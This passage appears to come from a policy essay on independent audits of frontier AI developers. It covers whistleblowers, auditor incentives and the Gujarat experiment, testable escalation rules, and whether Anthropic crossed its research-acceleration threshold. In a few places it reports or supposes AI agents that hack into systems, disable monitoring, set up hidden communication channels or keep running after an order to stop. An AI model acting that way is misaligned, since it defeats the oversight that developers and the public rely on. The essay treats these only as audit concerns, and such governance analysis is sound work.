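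SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if everything they say is true. The Act probably covers their jobs, but it doesn't cover reports to METR or Greenblatt. Balesni's conversations with a senior executive and a board member are closer to what the Act protects, but he would still have to show that he had reported a specific and substantial danger. A court might see a proposal about future model designs as ordinary research policy.

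Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face announced its own break-in before OpenAI said anything. It is much closer to the truth for incidents that stay inside a company, because only the staff could otherwise tell the public.

### Talking to embedded evaluators

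Anthropic and OpenAI have since set very different rules on how staff may talk to embedded evaluators. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team, according to UA.News. The company says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

Anthropic's exception for model architecture matters because the dispute at OpenAI was partly about architecture. An Anthropic employee with Balesni's worry could presumably tell METR that a model's reasoning had become harder to read, but could not explain the architecture that caused it.

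OpenAI's rules for Apollo Research require pre-approved contacts and formal confirmation of what employees say. Asking for confirmation can expose the source. If Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm an engineer's story about a monitoring failure, managers would learn that somebody had talked, and perhaps only three people knew about the failure. Apollo would do better to request several months of logs and find the failure there.

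### Confidentiality and the chilling effect

OpenAI has good reasons, besides protecting trade secrets, to control what its researchers tell outsiders. If secrets leaked through an evaluator, every developer would be more reluctant to give evaluators access. Staff who decide for themselves which secrets are safe to share will sometimes misjudge. A company also can't properly investigate a suspected leak if the messages have been deleted.

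Dismissals can silence even people who have no secrets to leak. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in making this claim, and nobody has measured the effect, but one would expect it when three prominent critics lose their jobs and nobody explains which rule they broke.

A small change in each person's willingness to speak can have a large effect on an audit. Suppose ten engineers know that nobody reads Northmere's logs, and each has a 30% chance of telling the auditor. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If a dismissal lowers each engineer's chance to 5%, the chance that the auditor hears about the problem falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If only two people know about a problem, the same change lowers the chance from 51% to about 10%. An auditor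 who hears no concerns therefore can't tell from that alone whether there is no problem or everyone is afraid to speak.

Clear rules would do more than loose ones to reduce the conflict between confidentiality and raising safety concerns. Northmere could forbid staff to describe model designs to an auditor, but guarantee that they may always describe an incident, a failed safeguard, a dropped test or a warning that managers rejected. Some cases would still fall under both rules, particularly when the design itself is the safety concern. In those cases, the company could let one or two members of the audit team hear the details on its premises.

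METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. For an interview to protect the person who speaks, privacy in the room is not enough. It would require at least the following:

- The auditor chooses whom to interview from a complete staff list, and can also approach contractors and people who have left. It interviews enough people that an invitation doesn't mark anyone as a complainer.
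- The company gives every employee written permission to speak, which overrides their confidentiality agreements for the agreed subjects.
- No manager, lawyer or colleague attends for the company, and nobody has to report the conversation afterwards.
- Staff can reach the auditor through a channel that the company can't read. The company computers that METR's team uses at Anthropic would be a poor place to arrange a confidential meeting.
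- The auditor keeps names out of its notes to the company and seeks supporting evidence with requests broad enough to hide the source. It explains at the start that it may have to break confidence if a court orders it to or if someone is in immediate danger.
- For a year or more afterwards, the company tells the auditor whenever it dismisses or disciplines any employee in the teams under audit, and gives written reasons. The auditor can then check for retaliation without revealing whom it interviewed.

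## Who pays, chooses and oversees the auditor

Employees who talk to an auditor may risk their jobs. The auditor may risk its own position by repeating what they say, because a company that chose its auditor can choose a milder one next year. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body to judge AI developers' answers about who controls them, and tests the body's independence by asking who pays its members and who can remove them. Those are good questions, but a company can influence an audit through at least six powers, only one of which involves money.

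### Six powers over an audit

| Power | How Northmere, the invented developer, could use it | Who else could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | Hire the firm with a reputation for mild reports | A regulator, or a lottery |
| Paying | Offer too little for a proper audit, or add a lucrative consulting contract | A fund that all developers pay into |
| Setting the scope | Limit the audit to the public chatbot | The law, or the auditor |
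| Granting access | Hand over the logs two days before the deadline | The law, with a right to report refusals |
| Controlling publication | Redact the finding that nobody reads the logs | The auditor, with an arbitrator for real secrets |
| Ending the work | Cancel the contract after an unfavourable draft | Nobody during a fixed term, except for misconduct |

One of these powers can be enough to spoil an audit. Suppose a regulator chooses and pays Northmere's auditor, but Northmere sets the scope. The auditor could examine the chatbot honestly and never learn about the four hundred internal copies. A company that only pays the auditor, at a rate someone else sets, has much less influence.

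Arrangements differ in who pays, chooses and oversees the auditor. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors, but the law sets the scope of the audit and gives the auditor a right to documents. METR takes no fee from Anthropic and controls most of what it publishes, but it is there at Anthropic's invitation.

Who can end an audit affects how freely the auditor uses its powers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' payment never to depend on the result, but they accept that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings.

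### Limiting access without refusing it

A company can usually restrict an examiner without refusing anything outright. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into three aspects: how much of the model an evaluator can use, what the company reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. The paper combines these into three Access Levels, which describe what an evaluator can see. The similarly named AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit provides.

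| Access Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs, including chains of thought and versions without refusals | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, the company's statements about its own tests, a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also train the model further on chosen data and see the probabilities behind its words | Also detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
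| AL3 | White-box: also inspect and change the model's internal activity | Also full internal test reports, the contents of datasets, and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

Evaluators need enough model access, documents and time, and more of one doesn't make up for too little of another. An evaluator looking for a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) may not find it with black-box access, however many documents the company supplies. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so Northmere could offer white-box access for one week, advertise its openness, and be fairly sure that the evaluators would find little.

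The minimum of 20 business days comes from the EU's Code of Practice. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is less than testers would get at even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the Code's vague phrases about "appropriate" access, but acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

These levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities, but organisational audits need enough time too. Two people given every internal message Northmere ever sent could make little use of them in three days.

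### Auditors who take no fee

METR doesn't charge the companies it evaluates, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with these models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Without access, an evaluator's staff have less interesting work and its donors have less reason to give.

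Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

A paid evaluator can have both problems. Anthropic is paying Accenture's AI business for evaluation, while another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to promote Anthropic's tools to large companies. An unfavourable evaluation could therefore hurt sales that Accenture is helping to make. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the conflict.

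A simple inequality describes the temptation. An auditor gains financially by softening a report when

q × V > p × L

V is the value, in fees or access, of keeping the relationship, and q is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing it. The opposing terms are p, the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and L, what the auditor would then lose.

Suppose an auditor values its relationship with Northmere at $15 million, and an honest report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. The honest report then costs the auditor $6 million on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $50 million, softening costs $2.5 million on average, so the auditor is financially better off softening the report. If the chance of exposure rises to 20%, softening costs $10 million on average, and the auditor is better off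 reporting honestly.

### Enron, credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Enron was an American energy company that hid its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from it the year before, more than half of that for work other than auditing. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Later, after Enron complained about an Andersen specialist who had objected to its accounting, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

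Regulators often try to keep audit firms from depending too much on one client by limiting the share of income that can come from it. Brundage and colleagues mention typical benchmarks of 10% or 15% of annual fees. But Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, well below both benchmarks, while mattering far more to the Houston office and the partner in charge. An AI auditor should therefore also measure dependence for each team. A small auditor whose only clients are five developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each, which exceeds both benchmarks.

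Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid credit rating agencies to rate how safe the packages were. If an agency thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor, according to Keller Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government had certified the agencies, but this did little to stop them from competing for business by being lenient.

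*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Shopping for a rating can distort the result even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 30% chance of mistakenly giving a bad package the top rating, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that tries all three and uses the best result has a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of getting the top rating. Northmere could likewise commission three draft audits and publish the most favourable. Requiring companies to disclose every auditor they engage would make this harder.

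At Boeing, the problem was that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let company employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, while Boeing still paid them and controlled their careers. Brundage and colleagues cite an internal survey in which 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In 2020, Congress limited this kind of self-certification for safety-critical systems.

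An overseer that delegates work also becomes less able to notice when it is done badly, because its own staff do less of it and lose the skill. An AI auditor would be in a similar position if Northmere's engineers ran the tests and selected the log entries, and the auditor only signed the summary.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, certain highly polluting plants there had to have a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. The rules already looked fairly strict. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

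Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly placed about half under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, roughly $900, which was enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
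- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The other plants kept the old system and reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Auditors reported that 93% of the plants under the old system were within the limit for airborne particles, but when the engineers repeated the readings, they found 59% of those plants over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the reported values were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than suspiciously low ones.

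The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from selecting more honest firms. This is encouraging because some psychologists had argued that auditors who become deeply involved with a client can't stay impartial.

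Plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to change.

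J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, gives the reduction as 28% for air and water pollutants together in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. That sounds more general than the paper's results. J-PAL also reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. The plant still pays, but at a fixed price, and software now chooses the auditor.

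The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect.

### What carries over to a few AI developers

Gujarat's old system had certified auditors, limits on how long they could stay with a client, and penalties for lying, yet it produced bad reports. A law that applied only those safeguards to AI auditors would probably be too weak. The experiment also suggests that better audits change a company's behaviour only if somebody acts on the findings.

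Random assignment is harder to copy because dozens of audit firms took part in Gujarat, while perhaps three organisations could lead an audit of a frontier developer. If two of them had recently worked for Northmere, only one would be left to assign. Northmere could also stay on good terms with all three, knowing that one of them would audit it. An auditor that needs access to unreleased models for its other research still depends on the industry's goodwill, whoever assigns its audits.

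Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because two people with the same equipment could measure the same chimney ten days apart. A second auditor can also repeat parts of an AI audit, such as taking another sample of alerts and counting how many a human reviewed, or rerunning a test if Northmere kept the same version of the model. But two honest auditors can disagree about whether a safety committee has enough authority, so paying the first auditor for agreeing with the second might teach the first to guess what the second will say.

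If there were only five developers, rechecking 20% of audits would leave four companies' audits unchecked each year, so it would be better to recheck a fifth of the work in every audit. Even then, the Gujarat system would help less when an honest auditor fails to ask the right question, because it mainly dealt with auditors who wrote down false numbers.

### The dispute over licensed private auditors

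Some people want private auditors to act as something close to regulators. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, proposes that the government set standards for outcomes and license independent verification organisations to judge whether developers meet them. As Scholl summarises the plan, developers would join voluntarily, and those that were certified would get partial protection from lawsuits. Freedman says this could "insulate the facts" from politics.

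Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, described a similar system in 2023, in which a private regulator could also impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Scholl says that Fathom's version lacks this power, so a verifier's only serious sanction would be to withdraw certification and lose the customer's fees. Anthropic would be one of the companies under such a system, which gives Clark both useful experience and an interest in the design.

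These plans are attractive because private bodies can pay specialists more than a government can and compete to invent better tests. Scholl expects them to compete on speed and price instead, as the rating agencies did. Buyers of AI may not object, because much of the harm would fall on other people. He also doubts that the threat of losing a licence or paying a fine would be enough, noting that FTX's accountants paid only $745,000 for their part in the cryptocurrency exchange's failure.

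I. The government would also struggle to tell which verifiers deserve to keep their licences.

If the yearly chance of disaster is 1% with a good verifier and 3% with a bad one, the chance of five years without a disaster is about 95% with the good verifier and 86% with the bad one. Five years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence of a verifier's quality.

Certification would also protect against lawsuits. Northmere would therefore have a reason to want the cheapest certificate that does this, even if its customers never asked for one.

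Scholl considers random assignment, which would stop companies choosing a lenient verifier, but objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. In Gujarat, auditors couldn't compete for clients but could earn more by being accurate. An AI scheme could likewise reward accurate verifiers, by giving them more assignments. Measuring accuracy is feasible for checks on records but much harder for judgements about catastrophic risk.

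Scholl's case against licensing alone is therefore strong, but it is weaker when licensing is combined with assignment and repeat checks. The bill in Congress that would license verifiers leaves each developer to hire its own, so his main objection still applies.

### Government examiners

A government can give its examiners a legal right to enter a company, demand records and return without an invitation. The examiners don't depend on the company for business, and they can use secret intelligence about hackers or weapons that a private auditor may never see. These are good reasons for frontier developers to have public examiners, as large banks do.

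Public employment doesn't guarantee independence, though. American banks can't dismiss an examiner, but some have been able to switch to a different agency. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. That agency got its funding from fees on the institutions it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue before failing in 2008. Congress later abolished the agency. A government that wants independent AI examiners should therefore not let developers choose among several agencies.

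Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because they doubt that governments can match private salaries and keep enough experts. But they also report that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, making it much larger than METR, so governments can hire good people if they pay for them.

Political pressure is harder to remove. A government that oversees audits may also buy a developer's models for its army, want the country to lead in AI, and prefer not to publish an embarrassing finding. Brundage and colleagues note that public reporting of government assessments is still uncommon. A sensible compromise would be for a public agency to choose the auditors and guarantee their access, while private specialists do some of the technical work and have the right to publish their findings.

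### Which remedies would help

Pooled fees stop an auditor's income from depending on one satisfied client. *Who Can Say No?* suggests a levy on AI laboratories and large investors, with two years of funding in place before the body it funds publishes its first judgement. The advance funding is a good idea because the body's members could criticise a contributor without endangering next month's salaries. But participation would be voluntary, so a laboratory could leave after the two years. With five equal contributors, one departure would remove 20% of the income, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

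Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers or business customers pay, but say there is too little evidence to recommend any one model. They see insurers as natural sponsors because insurers gain from measuring risk accurately. Insurers have this incentive only for losses up to the policy limit. If Northmere's policy pays at most $500 million, its insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $500 million or $50 billion.

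Assigning auditors would do more than pooling fees, because the company would no longer choose its auditor. A regulator could draw a lead auditor from an approved list for a fixed term, and let the company object only on grounds such as a conflict of interest. If the list is very short, the regulator could assign individuals from several organisations instead of whole firms. The company should not be able to end the term early.

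Cooling-off periods between auditing a company and working for it deal with personal ties. An auditor who hopes to work at Northmere next year has a reason to be lenient now, and one who left Northmere last year may be judging friends. But strict rules would exclude many of the few people who understand the systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor without such ties, and that lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company. The lead auditor could still be in charge in name only while the subcontractor does the real work, so they also suggest making the lead sign the findings.

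Liability gives auditors a financial reason to be careful, but only up to the amount they can pay. An auditor with $5 million can't pay damages of $1 billion, so the threat of larger damages does little except encourage it to refuse the most dangerous clients. Companies could also sue over honest reports that hurt their share price. The law should protect auditors who follow good practice from such suits, but keep reckless ones liable to the people they mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm.

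A body that inspects auditors would make the other remedies more credible. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit listed companies, investigates bad audits and can impose fines. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

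Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which could give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether both reach the same conclusion, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. To keep the body from serving one government or the industry, they would let several governments appoint and remove board members and reserve many seats for people from outside both AI and auditing. Because there are only a handful of developers, the body could recheck part of every audit, which the PCAOB could not do for thousands of listed companies.

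## Audit criteria and degrees of confidence

Even a completely independent auditor needs firm criteria to judge a company against. For a frontier developer, these can come from its own safety framework, the law, technical standards, or expert judgement of good practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Using several sources is sensible because each has a gap that another can partly fill.

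| Source of criteria | Who can change it | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company | Checking precise promises about the company's own systems | The company can promise very little |
| Law | Legislators and regulators | Holding every covered company to the same duties | It changes slowly, and in Illinois it mostly sends the auditor back to the framework |
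| Technical standards | Standards bodies | Checking that the company manages risk in an orderly way | They don't say how much danger is too much |
| Expert judgement | The auditor | Judging whether a control would work | Experts disagree, and the company can't always know the criterion in advance |

ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for AI management systems, covers only process. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looser and voluntary. It sorts the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. An auditor could use either document to ask whether anyone at Northmere, the invented developer, is responsible for measuring the risk from its four hundred internal copies, but not to decide when Northmere should switch the copies off.

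Expert reviewers can find problems that written rules miss. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. A rule that only required a risk report would not have caught these problems, since Anthropic had written one.

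Another expert might have accepted the same survey, though, and Anthropic could hardly have known in advance what sample size would satisfy METR. An auditor who relies on judgement should therefore tell the company at the start what kind of evidence would be good enough. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions.

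### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether the company did what it said it would do, and an adequacy audit checks whether that was enough. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) argue for having outsiders check whether a developer follows its own framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to cost money and create risks to information security and reputation. They outline minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. But a developer with a weak framework could pass even a very thorough compliance review.

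Suppose Northmere makes 12 promises in its framework, seven of which only require it to "consider" something, and keeps them all. A competitor makes 40 precise promises and keeps 36. A compliance report would give Northmere 100% and the competitor 90%, although the competitor is probably doing far more to control its risks.

The AI Safety Index of summer 2026 found missing thresholds and unclear decision authority in developers' safety arrangements. These gaps make a clean compliance report easier to get, because an auditor can't record a breach of a threshold that was never set, or identify who failed to halt a release if nobody clearly had the power to do so.

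An auditor can correct for some of this by refusing to count vague promises as kept. In Northmere's case, the report would then list five promises kept, none broken and seven too vague to test. Readers would see how little of the framework can be tested, but they would still need expert judgement to know whether the five testable promises are the right ones.

Breaking a rule is also different from creating a danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic missed the crossing of a threshold it had set itself, but did not put the public in grave danger.

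### Writing a criterion that an auditor can test

Many safety promises resemble this one: "Serious incidents are escalated promptly." An auditor can't test it, because the company decides afterwards what was serious, who had to hear about it and how long "promptly" lasts. A testable version for Northmere could look like this:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent, in testing or in use, obtains access that nobody gave it, alters or disables monitoring, sets up its own channel for communicating, or keeps running after an order to stop. The event counts even if no harm follows. |
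| Time limit | Four hours from the first record of the event by any person or tool |
| Responsible person | The incident lead on duty must tell the chief safety officer, who can stop any run. If the officer doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the lead must tell a named deputy with the same power. |
| Evidence | The original alert, the message and the reply, and a written decision to stop or continue, with reasons. Neither staff nor agents can edit the recorded times. |
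| Failure | Any event that took longer than four hours to reach the officer or the deputy. If a record is missing, the auditor treats the event as late. |

The events of summer 2026 are a rough test of this rule. The warning about the agents' message board took about six weeks to reach OpenAI's leaders. Under a rule like Northmere's, OpenAI would have failed before the end of May, without any need to argue about how serious the messages looked at the time.

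The four-hour limit is a guess, and someone has to assess whether it is adequate. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face was over within about two days. A company with a 72-hour limit could have complied and still told its safety chief after the attack had finished. A ten-minute limit would leave no time to check whether an alert was a false alarm.

Any rule this definite also tells a company how to get round it. Northmere could:

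- Relabel events. Staff decide that an agent who was told to hack can't obtain "access that nobody gave it". The auditor should therefore sample the alerts that staff dismissed as well as those they escalated.
- Start the clock late, by leaving an alert unopened over the weekend. Counting from the machine's record removes the benefit.
- Escalate everything. The safety chief receives 300 messages a day and approves each one in four seconds, always on time. An auditor who only checks deadlines would miss this, but one who reads the written reasons would not.
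- Look less. If Northmere switches off a detector, it has fewer events to escalate and a better record. The auditor can check for this by planting harmless test incidents.
- Appoint a safety chief who has the power to stop a run on paper and has never dared to use it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, and also warn against audits becoming a "checkbox exercise". These aims conflict a little, because more exact rules leave a company less room to argue about its results but also encourage everyone to look only at what the rules mention. The auditor should be able to report both that Northmere met a rule and that the rule isn't working.

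Developers have started to write some goals in testable form. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves one from February 2026 about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic would build an internal method, by 1 January 2027, for finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as capable as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and a report would compare the two. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

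This goal has a date, a measure and a form of evidence, which makes it much better than a promise to test safeguards "rigorously". But Anthropic judged its own success, and a company could make the target easier to meet by cutting its bounty rewards, which would attract fewer skilled participants. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but an auditor would want to see how many people took part, and for what prizes, before and after the company set the goal.

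### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its AI much harder to steal. Whether those measures are on time therefore depends on when the company crosses the threshold.

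Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

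Over the following months, Anthropic and METR took several positions that seem to contradict each other. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes Anthropic's November documents, and Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* gives the dates of the company's two stock market filings.

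| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report, public version | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | The same report, private version | The central estimate is just below 2, but exceeding 2 "seems plausible" |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| 2 November | Anthropic's prospectus for investors | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
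| 5 November | METR's report | Progress is about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only outside evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen staff interviews. thezvi quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, internal documents on AI's contributions to research,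 and figures on training, computing and headcount.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded more broadly that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

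The two sides disagree about the facts less than the headlines suggest. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the research although "it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The main factual problem is that nobody can measure the pace precisely enough. The interval around 1.9 runs from well below 2 to well above it. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may mean either that Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower than it was, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

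According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledges that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Outsiders can't weigh the rest of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. METR's staff evidently found the hidden evidence persuasive, but a reader who distrusts the benchmark index has little other evidence to judge by. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much".

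The dates explain a good part of the disagreement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models in METR's data finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's staff may not have had results from the last of these when they wrote the card of 22 September. The Opus card put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

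A report may, however, understate the facts even as of its own date. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as finding that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" at that time. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, according to Brinsa. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", is technically correct for 1.97, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In partial defence of that wording, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

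**The wording.** This does the most to keep the disagreement going, because honest people could apply the threshold to the same data and reach different answers. At least five points are open:

- Expecting or observing. In August, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and its models were still improving. If "expects" covers the next few months, the company had probably met the threshold by then. On 10 November it used exactly this route, relying on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.
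- The baseline. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024, but the framework refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in METR's baseline period and now rises by 19, which gives 1.9. If it had once sustained 12 points a year, the ratio would be only about 1.6. METR itself notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.
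- AI's share. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. A threshold that requires a doubling from AI alone is still some way off, since progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate. A threshold that requires a doubling with AI as a plausible main cause is almost exactly where METR put the company.
- A model or the company. The card of 9 November and the filing of 10 November can both be true, as Zinner points out, because one concerns Mythos 5.2 and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.
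- The burden of proof. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 counts as crossing if the company must act when a doubling is plausible. It doesn't count if the company may wait until a doubling is proven.

"Progress" can also refer to very different quantities. Cotra treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and better methods. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding new methods. In that simple model, methods speed up only by the square root of the speed-up in labour, so labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3).

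On this model, a company that had set its threshold at "AI doubles our researchers' output" would have crossed it much earlier than a company whose threshold referred to overall capabilities. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company.

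Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and she had neither worked on the report nor seen the unredacted version. Her reading is reasonable given the wording as she paraphrases it, and four days later Anthropic announced the same conclusion on different grounds. Whether Anthropic should have said so in the summer is still disputed. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic should have, and the August estimates support METR's view if "expects" has its ordinary meaning.

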